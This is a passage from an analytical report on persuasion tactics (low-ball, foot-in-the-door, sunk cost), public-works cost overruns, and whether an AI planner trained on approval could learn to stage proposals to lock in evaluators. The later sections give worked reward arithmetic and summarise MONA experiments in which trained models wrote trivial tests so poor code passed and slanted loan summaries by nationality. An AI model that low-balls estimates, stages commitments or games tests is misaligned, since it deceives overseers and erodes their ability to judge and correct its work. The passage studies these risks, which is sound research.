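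This can't be a general rule, because the experiments that Ferguson and colleagues pooled all took place in one session and still produced a sizable average effect. Dolinski's summary of earlier meta-analyses also reports that the technique works with one requester or two and that the delay between requests matters little. Still, the result shows one situation where the tactic can go wrong.

A planner that returns after days or weeks to ask for approval of a project's next stage resembles one of the combinations that worked, in which the same requester came back after a delay. A coding agent that asks for one permission after another is closer to the combination that failed, except that its requests don't usually get bigger.

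### The low-ball is a closer match

A planner that wins approval for a plan and then reveals a higher cost is using a tactic closer to the low-ball than to the foot-in-the-door. Cialdini and colleagues introduced the low-ball to psychology in 1978. They invited students to take part in an experiment and told some of them that it started at 7 a.m. only after they had agreed. Of the 34 students in this group, 18 turned up. Of the 29 students who were told the time before they answered, 7 turned up.

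Burger and Caputo pooled 19 comparisons of this kind. In the low-ball groups, 53.7% of people complied after the terms got worse, compared with 32.6% of people who heard those terms at the start. The odds of compliance were 2.4 times as high in the low-ball groups. Ferguson and colleagues found an effect of similar size for the foot-in-the-door technique, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

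The low-ball also separates the effect of agreeing from the effects of other things that carry over between stages. The more demanding terms normally come right after the first yes, when there is no half-finished work and no money to write off. The student on the phone had only said yes, whereas the manager in the database example also faced a real exit cost and had a record of past spending.

The pooled figure has two weaknesses. Burger and Caputo counted only published articles in English, so failed experiments that went unpublished are missing. They also simply added up all the participants, so a few large or lopsided experiments can influence the total. But 15 of the 19 comparisons went in the expected direction, and the four exceptions have something in common.

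### How far the price can rise

All four involved a steep increase in price. In the clearest, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to donate to the American Cancer Society. The control group heard a single request for $2. The other groups heard a request for a smaller sum and, if they agreed, a second request for the rest of the $2, which would go to a special cancer program.

| First request | Added request | Rise in price | Gave the full $2 |
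|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | None | None | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 300% | 4 of 37 (11%) |

The smallest increase did best, and the largest did worse than asking for $2 outright. The difference between 15 donors and 4 is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between 15 and the control group's 10 could be chance, so the study is better evidence that large increases fail than that small ones succeed. Because the extra money was for a separate program, the study is also partly a test of the foot-in-the-door technique.

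Burger and Caputo then combined the five comparisons in which the price rose by at least half. In these, 27.6% of people in the low-ball groups complied, against 35.5% of the controls. The reversal could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have hidden a gain as large as the 21 points found across all 19 comparisons. The result is partly circular, because Burger and Caputo chose the 50% cutoff with Wang's results in mind and then included those results in the comparison. In one of the five comparisons, the low-ball group was 17 points ahead.

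They suggest two reasons why steep rises might fail. People may resist because they feel manipulated (reactance), since a raffle ticket that goes from $5 to $15 looks like a trick. People may also use the first price as an anchor and accept a new price only if it is reasonably close. Nobody had tested either explanation directly when they wrote.

The planner in the last section priced its plan at 90, but the plan really cost 150. That is a rise of two-thirds, in the range where the low-ball stopped working. If the evaluator finishes the plan anyway, her earlier agreement is probably not the reason. She has 90 still to pay and will receive 100, which is enough to explain her decision.

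A planner could also reveal the same overrun in two parts, from 90 to 120 and then to 150, so that each rise is no more than a third of the previous price. If people keep comparing the price with 90, the second rise takes the total out of range. If they compare it with the last price they accepted, both rises might pass. The low-ball as Burger and Caputo define it has only one rise, so we can't tell from the pooled evidence which comparison people would make.

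Evidence is mixed on whether the foot-in-the-door technique works better when the first request is larger. Self-perception theory implies that it should, because people infer more about themselves from doing a bigger favor, and Ferguson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in support. Dolinski reads the older meta-analyses as showing that the difficulty of the first request hardly matters. Neither view favors making the first step as small as possible, though a planner might still do so because a small step is easier to approve.

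### Who asks the second time

Burger and Petty (1981) tested whether the low-ball depends on the same person making the request and then raising the price. In their first experiment, 11 of 20 people complied at the higher price when the same requester raised it, compared with 4 of 20 in a control group who heard only the higher price. When a different person raised it, compliance was no higher than in the control group. Across two of their studies, changing the requester weakened or removed the effect.

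They concluded that people feel committed at least partly to the requester, and not only to the action. They also found that people who had agreed to a first request but had no chance to carry it out were more willing to grant the same person a second one, presumably because they felt they still owed something.

Cialdini and colleagues explained the low-ball technique as the result of people feeling committed to the action they had agreed to. In their experiments, it worked only when people had freely chosen to agree, and it worked even when the requester took away an attractive feature instead of adding a burden. But Burger and Caputo point out that both results are equally consistent with people feeling committed to the requester.

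A third explanation is self-presentation. People may stick to an agreement to avoid looking insincere, lazy or cheap. Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some participants before they could answer the first request aloud, and these people accepted the higher price less often than those who had said yes. This result fits self-presentation, but it also fits the other two explanations, because people feel more bound by any commitment they have stated in public. In the experiments described here, only changing the requester gave a result that clearly favors one explanation over another.

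The foot-in-the-door effect seems to depend less than the low-ball on the same person making both requests. In the billboard study, people who had signed a petition were still more likely to accept a billboard when a different person asked them two weeks later, even though the billboard was about a different subject. A low-ball seems to lose much of its effect when someone else reveals the less favorable terms.

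An organization might therefore try having a second planner present any cost increase. It's unclear whether the evaluator would see that planner as a new requester. If both planners are copies of the same model, or write under the same product name, she may see them as one. She may also never have felt that she owed the software anything, in which case obligation was never part of the effect.

### From favors to paid reviews

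A reviewer judging a plan is in a very different position from someone asked for a favor at her front door. The person at the door decides in seconds, usually about a good cause, and gives her own time or money. The reviewer has documents and perhaps a day to read them, and she spends her employer's money. Turning down bad proposals is part of her job, and refusing isn't unkind to anyone. These differences probably weaken any effect that depends on wanting to help, and the results with commercial requests also suggest this.

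The results on payment are harder to apply to a salaried reviewer. In the experiment on pedestrian safety, the paid participants received money for agreeing, so they could attribute their agreement to the money. A salaried reviewer gets the same pay whether she approves or rejects a proposal. She can attribute reading it to her salary, but not approving it, so she can still conclude that she must have thought the project was worth doing. A reviewer whose bonus depended on the number of projects she approved would be more like the paid participants.

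The low-ball could be stronger in professional review. Experiments suggest that it works better when people agree publicly and by free choice, and a reviewer approves plans under her own name, in a record her colleagues can read, and usually by free choice. She also has more to lose by looking inconsistent than a student who changes his mind about getting up early. But her colleagues can also see a cost overrun, and if she suspects that the first figure was deliberately low, she may push back harder than someone asked for another 50 cents.

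Participants in these experiments encountered the tactic only once. A reviewer who works with the same planner for a year can notice that its first estimates are always low and start adding to them, as people do with builders' estimates. The experiments don't show how quickly she would learn this, or whether twenty small approvals would make her more likely to approve the next step than one would.

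This research is best used as a list of conditions to watch for, including agreement given publicly and freely, the same requester both times, and a modest rise in price. The 21-point gap is a poor predictor of how a professional reviewer would behave. If it carried over in full, a reviewer who would have approved a third of such plans at their true price would approve a little over half after a low first quote, before any money had been spent.

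## Why do people keep paying for failing projects, and do planners take advantage?

A low-ball can succeed before anyone has spent any money. Once a project is under way, the evaluator has also spent money on it and may have bad results to explain. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people in that position put more money into a failing project than they should. Researchers who study railways, roads and bridges have asked whether promoters quote a low price because they expect nobody to stop the work later.

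All of this evidence is about people. The evidence for a sunk cost bias is stronger for small personal choices than for the business decisions that made the idea famous. First estimates for public works also tend to be too low, though researchers disagree about why.

### Responsibility for the first decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive allocating research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million. Others learned that someone else had already chosen. The students then read how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

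*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen which division of a company to fund later gave that division 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well, a gap of almost $4 million. Bad news had a weaker effect on students who hadn't made the first choice. The company had spent the same $10 million whether or not the students had made that choice, so the difference seems to come from having made it. The usual explanation is self-justification, meaning that people invest more to prove that their earlier choice was sound.

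But Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students couldn't work out which division would earn more from the money, so no answer was wrong. A student could reasonably think that research takes more than five years to pay off, or that the weaker division needed the money more. The experiment shows that responsibility and bad news changed people's choices, but not whether those choices were bad.

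Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons, using Staw's figures but changing the decision to one about advertising or product design. All participants made the first choice themselves.

| Experiment | Decision and period of results | People | Share given to the first choice after bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | Research, five years | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 1 | Advertising, five years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
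| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising, five years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising, five quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising, five years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising, five quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design, five years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
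| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design, five quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven, people gave slightly more after good news. The change of subject from research to advertising may not explain this, although advertising pays off faster and so gives people less reason to wait. Singer and Singer had already repeated the bad-news half of the original research version with 96 people, who gave their first choice only 46%.

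Recent attempts haven't reproduced the original figure. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead put more money into more promising projects. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure and a mixed result from 2022. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

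*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found conditional support in a working organization for the idea that people escalate their commitment less when someone else made the first decision. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but the gap of 19 points doesn't reliably show how large its effect usually is.

### Theater tickets and a doomed aircraft

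Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of the amount people paid. Their field experiment used the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater. They randomly assigned each person to pay the full $15, get $2 off or get $7 off. They left out six people who had bought as couples, because a couple would decide together whether to go.

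Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average. The 19 people with the small discount used 3.32, and the 17 with the large one used 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

Everyone had already spent their money and could see the same plays, so it is hard to find a rational reason for the gap in attendance. But the groups were small, and the differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount, which is odd because if people were trying to get value from what they had spent, the group that had spent only $8 should have gone least. The experiment is famous partly because real people used real tickets. It deserves some weight, but it needs to be repeated with larger groups.

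In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend. They could use only one, and they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Even so, 33 chose the expensive one. Teaching people about sunk costs didn't seem to help. When an economics professor gave the same question to a class that had just covered the subject, about a third chose the expensive trip, much like students who had never taken economics.

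In another question, which is closer to a staged proposal, an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane, but only 10 of another 60 (17%) would put $1 million into starting such a plane from nothing.

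Arkes and Blumer noticed that a $1 million plane might sound inferior to a $10 million one, so they changed the price of the new plane to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. But some of the gap between the groups may still be a rational response to the smaller bill that remained for the first group. Those students could get a $10 million plane for one more million, while students in the other groups had to pay the plane's full price, whether $1 million or $10 million. The rival's plane makes it doubtful that finishing was worth even $1 million, but the students weren't told what the finished plane would earn.

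Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average when the company had already spent the money and 34% when it hadn't. An evaluator might therefore keep approving a project because she has become too hopeful about it, without thinking that she is wasting money.

Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people hate to look wasteful. Another of their questions shows how this could lead people to keep a plan when a better one appears. A printing firm can spend $10,000 on a bankrupt competitor's press that is 50% faster than its own and costs half as much to run. When the firm had just bought delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy the press, compared with 43 of 81 when it had just bought a different new press. In the database example, a manager who thought this way might turn down a better system because she had just paid to convert the records for the old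 plan.

*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* gives the waste explanation some support. It repeated three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes, and two of them replicated.

### When someone else has paid

An evaluator usually approves spending from her employer's budget, so it matters whether the sunk-cost bias depends on having spent one's own money. Arkes and Blumer expected the bias to be weaker when people's own money wasn't involved, but their results were unclear. When the question about the plane described a company in the third person, the share willing to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. When the ski trips were free prizes from a radio station, 44 of 86 students still chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as when students imagined paying for the trips.

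Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, tested this more thoroughly, in eight experiments with 6,076 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes the first four. In one scenario, a person at a potluck has taken a slice of cake so rich that a couple of bites are enough. Participants were more willing to finish it if the cake had cost $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away than if it had cost $15 nearby, whether they or a friend had bought it.

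The same effect appeared with flights. Participants imagined having non-refundable tickets to Cancun and Montreal for the same weekend, and more of them chose the trip they liked less when its ticket had cost more, even if friends had paid. In another experiment, participants decided whether to continue an activity already under way, either cello lessons or an airline's research project, which is closer to approving another stage of a plan.

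Wanting to please a friend can't easily explain all of this. In a second version of the cake scenario, choices didn't clearly differ depending on whether the buyer was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger. Across the experiments, whether the buyer would see the participant's choice didn't matter either. A preprint, *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste*, reports the effect even when the resource could be used for something else, which counts against the idea that people are only avoiding waste.

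These results weaken the hope, from the earlier arithmetic, that someone who takes over after the first stage will have no past spending to defend. An evaluator who took no part in the earlier approvals doesn't have to justify her own choice, but she could still give weight to what her predecessor spent. How much weight is unknown, because participants in these scenarios were dealing with cakes and holidays and had no professional duty to consider future costs.

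### How much of this is a mistake?

*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates two situations that people often treat as one. In a utilization decision, someone has finished paying and must choose which thing to use, as with the two ski trips. In a progress decision, someone must choose whether to keep paying, as with the plane. Staged proposals involve progress decisions, but the evidence of error is clearer for utilization decisions, because the remaining cost, the chance of success and the information gained so far don't complicate them.

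In one experiment with real stakes, some people kept what they had worked for despite having almost no sensible reason to. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, accounted for about a third of this, which leaves roughly 15% of people whose choice fits a sunk cost bias. People who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to keep the worse lottery, so some may not have thought the offer through.

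*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from actual behavior as limited and inconsistent, in contrast to a large body of survey results. Roth and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis is also limited, because most experiments in this field use hypothetical scenarios. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people commit more to a failing project when they have already spent more money or time on it. This could reflect a bias, or people could be sensibly continuing because they have less left to pay.

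The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* is more skeptical, arguing that Sleesman's review groups several different behaviors under one name, including managers protecting their image and decision-makers lacking information or alternatives. It also argues that the convincing cases of waste come from organizations, where the cause is usually politics or incentives. Its main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the bias one of its names. The British government privately considered the project a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles (a high exit cost, in this report's terms) kept both Britain and France from pulling out.

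Incentives can produce the same result. A manager who reasons correctly about sunk costs may still gain by continuing a project that loses money for the firm if her career depends on avoiding a visible failure.

The experiments only partly refute the skeptics. Theater tickets, ski trips and Ronayne's lotteries involve no colleagues, contracts or careers, and some people still chose badly, so the bias is real, at least when the stakes are small. The skeptics' case is stronger for Staw's divisions and the unfinished plane, where continuing could be reasonable. They also have some support from two studies that Armstrong and colleagues cite, in which people escalated at first but stopped after repeated bad news. Repeated overruns may therefore make an evaluator less willing to approve the next payment, rather than more.

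The reason an evaluator keeps funding a failing project matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a planner than it does to a psychologist. The evaluator may dislike waste, fear for her career or rationally want to finish the project because the remaining work is cheap. A planner could benefit from any of these motives, and it would submit much the same proposals in each case.

### Do human planners count on it?

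Some planners do take advantage of people's tendency to keep paying for failing projects. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the license, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat this as an appeal to irrational thinking, but finishing a nearly complete plant may be rational. A related management paper, *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (Schwenk, 1985), models how executives could secure people's commitment to a strategy by encouraging particular biases in them.

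One quotation is weak evidence of how common this is. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) provides the largest early body of evidence. It compares the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total. The estimates are those available when the authorities decided to build, and the costs are adjusted for inflation. Actual costs were higher than estimated in 86% of projects, and across all the projects they were 28% higher on average.

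| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used every project with reliable data instead of a random sample. They think this makes their overrun figures too low, since managers with bad overruns have reason to keep their accounts private.

They argue that lying explains the pattern best. If the mistakes were honest, forecasters should overestimate costs as well as underestimate them, and should improve with practice. But the errors were mostly underestimates, and the data showed no improvement over 70 years. They reject optimism as an explanation because a whole profession would be unlikely to stay hopeful for that long without learning from its mistakes. Promoters also had a lot to gain from a low estimate and little to fear if it proved wrong.

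They also describe promoters who use salami tactics to make the cost look low. For example, a promoter might leave out safety work that the project will obviously need, then add it after the project has passed the first decision.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that they have little direct evidence of intent. Most of it comes from Martin Wachs's interviews with people who had worked on American transit plans. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. One had repeatedly lowered the cost forecasts and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. Wachs's sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they haven't conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

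### Lies, optimism, scope or selection

Some critics think it is unfair to compare a project's final bill with its first estimate, because projects change. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences to a light rail line, so it got more for the extra money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave such items out at the start because including them would make approval harder. That is plausible for crossings and fences that anyone could have foreseen, but less plausible for a demand that arises halfway through. We can't tell the two apart from total costs alone.

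The case against optimism as an explanation is also weaker than it looks. A large project can take ten years or more, so a forecaster may see only a few of his own estimates tested in a career and have little chance to learn from them. Flyvbjerg, who helped make that case, has since called behavioral bias the root cause of overruns, which gives self-deception a bigger role. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) disputes that account too. It argues that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own tasks, rests on artifacts of the research methods.

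Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, explain how costs can overrun even when forecasters are honest and not optimistic. Suppose that 100 possible railways would each cost 100 and be worth 110. Forecasters estimate the cost at 80 for half of them and 120 for the other half, so their estimates are right on average. A government that approves every railway with an estimate below 110 will build only the 50 with low estimates, and all 50 will overrun by 25%. The government never builds the other 50, so their overestimates don't appear in the record of completed projects.

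Selection accounts for both of the facts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought honest error couldn't explain. The errors are one-sided because projects with underestimated costs are more likely to be approved, and they persist because projects are still chosen this way. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that some bias of this kind must appear whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Their examples suggest that the effect can be substantial, but they don't rule out lying. We can't directly measure how much of the 28% selection explains, because the rejected projects were never built and have no true costs to compare with their forecasts.

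The example also shows that a project can go over budget and still have been worth approving, since all 50 railways were worth more than they cost. An earlier version of their work, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), similarly finds that the ratio of benefits to costs is still useful for choosing projects even when both are very uncertain.

### Committed before the formal decision

All of these comparisons depend on knowing when someone decided to build. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) studied two Dutch railways in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*. The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometers from Rotterdam toward Germany, and HSL-South is the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Brussels and Paris. The formal decision on both dates from 1996, but Cantarelli and colleagues concluded that the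 real decision, the point of no return, came in 1992, when the government began a planning procedure for each.

| Railway | Final cost | Overrun since 1996 | Overrun since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

These figures imply that, before the formal decision, the estimate for the Betuweroute rose from about €2.8 billion to €4.1 billion and the estimate for HSL-South rose from about €1.4 billion to €3.4 billion. Most of the Betuweroute's cost growth came while the government was supposedly still deciding, so the project looks fairly well estimated by the official measure.

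The lock-in came mostly from political commitments and very little from money already spent. The government put the Betuweroute in a national plan in 1990, before anyone had properly studied alternatives such as carrying more freight by inland waterway. It then made an agreement with Germany about the connection. When critics asked whether the country needed the line at all, the cabinet started the planning procedure while research on that question continued. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that the cabinet had meant to make the decision harder to reverse. Politicians also feared losing credibility if they changed their minds. They ignored a government research bureau's finding that there was enough spare capacity to build the line in phases, which might have let them learn more before committing to the rest.

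The financing of both projects resembles a low-ball. The plan for the Betuweroute assumed private investment, and some political parties made that a condition of their support. By the time private financing proved impossible, the project had gone too far to abandon, and those parties felt deceived. The plan for HSL-South assumed that private investors would pay half, a figure apparently based more on the ministry's ambitions than on investors' interest.

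Two troubled projects can't show how often this happens. Cantarelli and colleagues also count so many things as signs of lock-in, from political motives to a fixed design speed, that most large projects would show a few. They judged the point of no return in hindsight, and another researcher could reasonably choose a later date and get a smaller overrun. Still, the cases show how a formal approval can come too late to be a real choice. An evaluator is in a similar position to the Dutch parliament in 1996 if they first see a plan after its promoter has signed agreements and dropped the alternatives.

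### Competition without deception

Selection becomes stronger when several planners compete for one approval. Suppose a job costs 100, and an honest planner is equally likely to estimate 80, 100 or 120. With one planner, the average estimate is 100. With three independent planners and an evaluator who picks the lowest bid, the winning estimate averages about 87, and it is 80 in about 70% of cases. The evaluator should expect an overrun even though each planner is honest and right on average, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

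Repeated competition could make low estimates routine. Planners who leave things out of their estimates win more work, whether they do so deliberately or from optimism or carelessness. If funders keep hiring the winners and other planners copy them, the methods that produce low estimates will spread, even if nobody involved understands why they succeed. This is an inference from how selection works, since the studies of public works didn't follow individual planners over time.

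Rail overruns are more than twice as large as road overruns, which fits the idea. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because American cities compete for federal transit grants, whereas states receive most of their highway money by formula. But rail costs may also be harder to estimate, and noisier estimates would increase the effect of selection too.

Funders who learn to expect low estimates can put honest planners at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a funder adds 28%, the average overrun in the 258 projects, to every bid. If a project will cost 100, a planner who leaves out a fifth of the cost and bids 80 has the bid adjusted to about 102, while an honest bid of 100 becomes 128. Unless the funder can tell the two apart, the honest planner loses with or without the adjustment.

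## Could a planner trained on approval learn to stage its proposals?

Competition can spread low estimates among human planners even if none of them understands why those estimates win. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to train many AI models to act over several steps, can similarly make rewarded behavior more frequent within a single model, even if the model doesn't represent why the behavior worked. If the reward is approval, a planner could in principle learn to exploit the evaluator by staging its proposals. Simple arithmetic and experiments with related strategies support this possibility.

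### How training on approval works

A model begins training with a policy, which is its set of tendencies to take each possible action in each situation. The model attempts a task, and a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, so over many attempts the policy shifts toward whatever scores well.

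*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for tasks with several steps. At each turn, the model sees the history, chooses an action, and receives a response from its environment. After a limited number of turns, a checking procedure scores the whole sequence. For a planner, each action would be a proposal, and each response would be the evaluator's verdict plus any news from the executor. The score might be the number of approvals.

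To teach staging, training also has to reward early proposals for approvals that come later. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a common method in which the system makes several attempts at the same task, compares their final rewards, and applies each attempt's result to every turn in it. Suppose a planner's attempts average 1.2 approvals and one of them gets 2. Training makes every proposal in that attempt more likely, including the first, even if the first didn't contribute to the success.

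A planner can learn exploitative staging this way only if the early step changes something that affects later approvals and training credits the early step for those approvals. The planner must also sometimes try the sequence, because training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs.

### A pilot and a commitment

Suppose the planner in the database example earns a reward of 1 for each approval and can open with either a reversible pilot on a few hundred records or the full conversion, which is hard to undo. The evaluator approves either opening 80% of the time, and the project ends if she rejects it. She approves the next request 40% of the time after the pilot and 70% of the time after the full conversion.

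| Opening | Reward expected from the opening | Reward expected from the next request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible pilot | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Hard-to-undo step | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 1.36 |

Training on the total favors the hard-to-undo step. Training on the immediate step alone is indifferent, because both openings earn 0.80.

The hard-to-undo step would still have a higher total than the pilot if the evaluator approved it less often, down to about 66% of the time. This is because its total is 1.7 times its own approval rate. Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying the next reward by a number below 1. A discount of 0.9 shrinks the lead from 0.24 to about 0.22. The lead disappears only if the discount is 0, which means later rewards are ignored.

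A planner trained on approval gets the same reward whether the evaluator approves the second request out of bias or good sense, so training could teach it to stage its proposals even if the evaluator is perfectly rational.

The pilot may be at a disadvantage partly because it is useful. If it shows that the billing software can't read the new format, the evaluator may sensibly refuse to go on. Her refusal avoids a bad project, but it counts as a failure for the planner, which is rewarded for approvals.

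### Small requests can pay at once

A planner could also learn to make small requests even if one approval has no effect on the next. Suppose an evaluator approves a complete plan 60% of the time and a small first request 95% of the time. Even training that rewards only the immediate step would favor the small request. If the planner is rewarded for each approval, it has another incentive to split the plan. In the earlier example, the twelve steps of 9 that passed below the review threshold would earn a reward of 12, while the same plan in a single request could earn at most 1.

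Models trained to solve math problems have done something close to this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which models raised their scores without improving their answers, either by adding many correct but unnecessary steps or by using very few steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, use the term "step inflation" for splitting work into too many sub-steps when each correct step earns reward.

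One of the reward formulas they tested shows how padding can raise a solution's score. It gives 40% of its weight to the share of steps that a checking model judges correct. A five-step solution with one mistake scores 0.32 out of 0.40 on that part. Adding fifteen correct but pointless steps raises the score to 0.38.

Padding a solution doesn't commit anyone to anything, so these results are evidence about step size, not entrapment. But a preference for small first steps could make entrapment easier for training to find. Training would first reward the planner for small requests, so it would try many small first steps. Some would happen to be hard to undo, and if later approvals followed those more often, training on total approval would reinforce them further.

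### MONA and multi-step reward hacking

The closest research on how such strategies arise is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. The paper calls it multi-step when a model follows an undesired strategy over several steps and earns a high total reward, and at least two of those steps were needed together to reach that total but were not enough individually.

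A full conversion followed by a costly billing request would fit the definition if the request usually fails without the conversion. Slicing is less clear. If each small request is approved on its own merits, slicing looks more like a single-step hack repeated many times.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the current reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, possibly discounted. MONA drops the later rewards and maximizes *I* + *A*, where *I* is the immediate reward for the step and *A* is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to make long plans, but it learns foresight from the overseer's judgment instead of from later rewards.

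Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates. They draw the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A model has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its current decision, through that thing, to a reward used to train that decision. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, while under MONA they run only through the state that the current step produces, the step's immediate reward and the overseer's approval of the step.

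In the two-opening example, ordinary training therefore gives the planner an incentive to change the conditions of the second approval. MONA doesn't, though a planner trained with it still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

A model may not act on an incentive that appears in a diagram. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it may have too little data, training or capacity to do so. But the theorem doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the first step of a hack could earn high approval for some unrelated reason, and the model would then be in a position to exploit that step.

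### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces multi-step hacks by building three environments in which an early step could make later reward easier to get. They compared ordinary training with MONA in each. In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training also credited the first step with reward from the second.

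| Environment | Early step | Later advantage | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Write very easy tests | Poor code passes | Trivial tests and poor code | More varied tests and better code |
| Judging loans | Hint at nationality in a summary | Decisions match biased records | Decisions depended on nationality | No such dependence |
| Moving boxes | Block a camera | Score twice | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Scored once, as intended |

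In the coding environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing trivial tests, typically the same one ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests.

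This environment most resembles staging, because the first step met the standard applied to it and lowered the standard for the second. It was also somewhat artificial. The model already wrote good code, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer.

In the loan environment, the model had to summarize an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the records so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicted the answer only 70% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. Its summaries described the same finances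 in a more doubtful tone when the applicant was English.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave these summaries to an untrained copy of the model to test how much success depended on coordination between the two steps. Early in training, the untrained copy could exploit the hints too. Later, the trained model became increasingly better than the copy at using them to make the decision. It had first learned to write summaries that would sway almost any reader, then learned to coordinate the two steps. A planner might learn staging in the same order, starting with an opening proposal that happens to help and later improving the request that follows it, but nobody has shown this.

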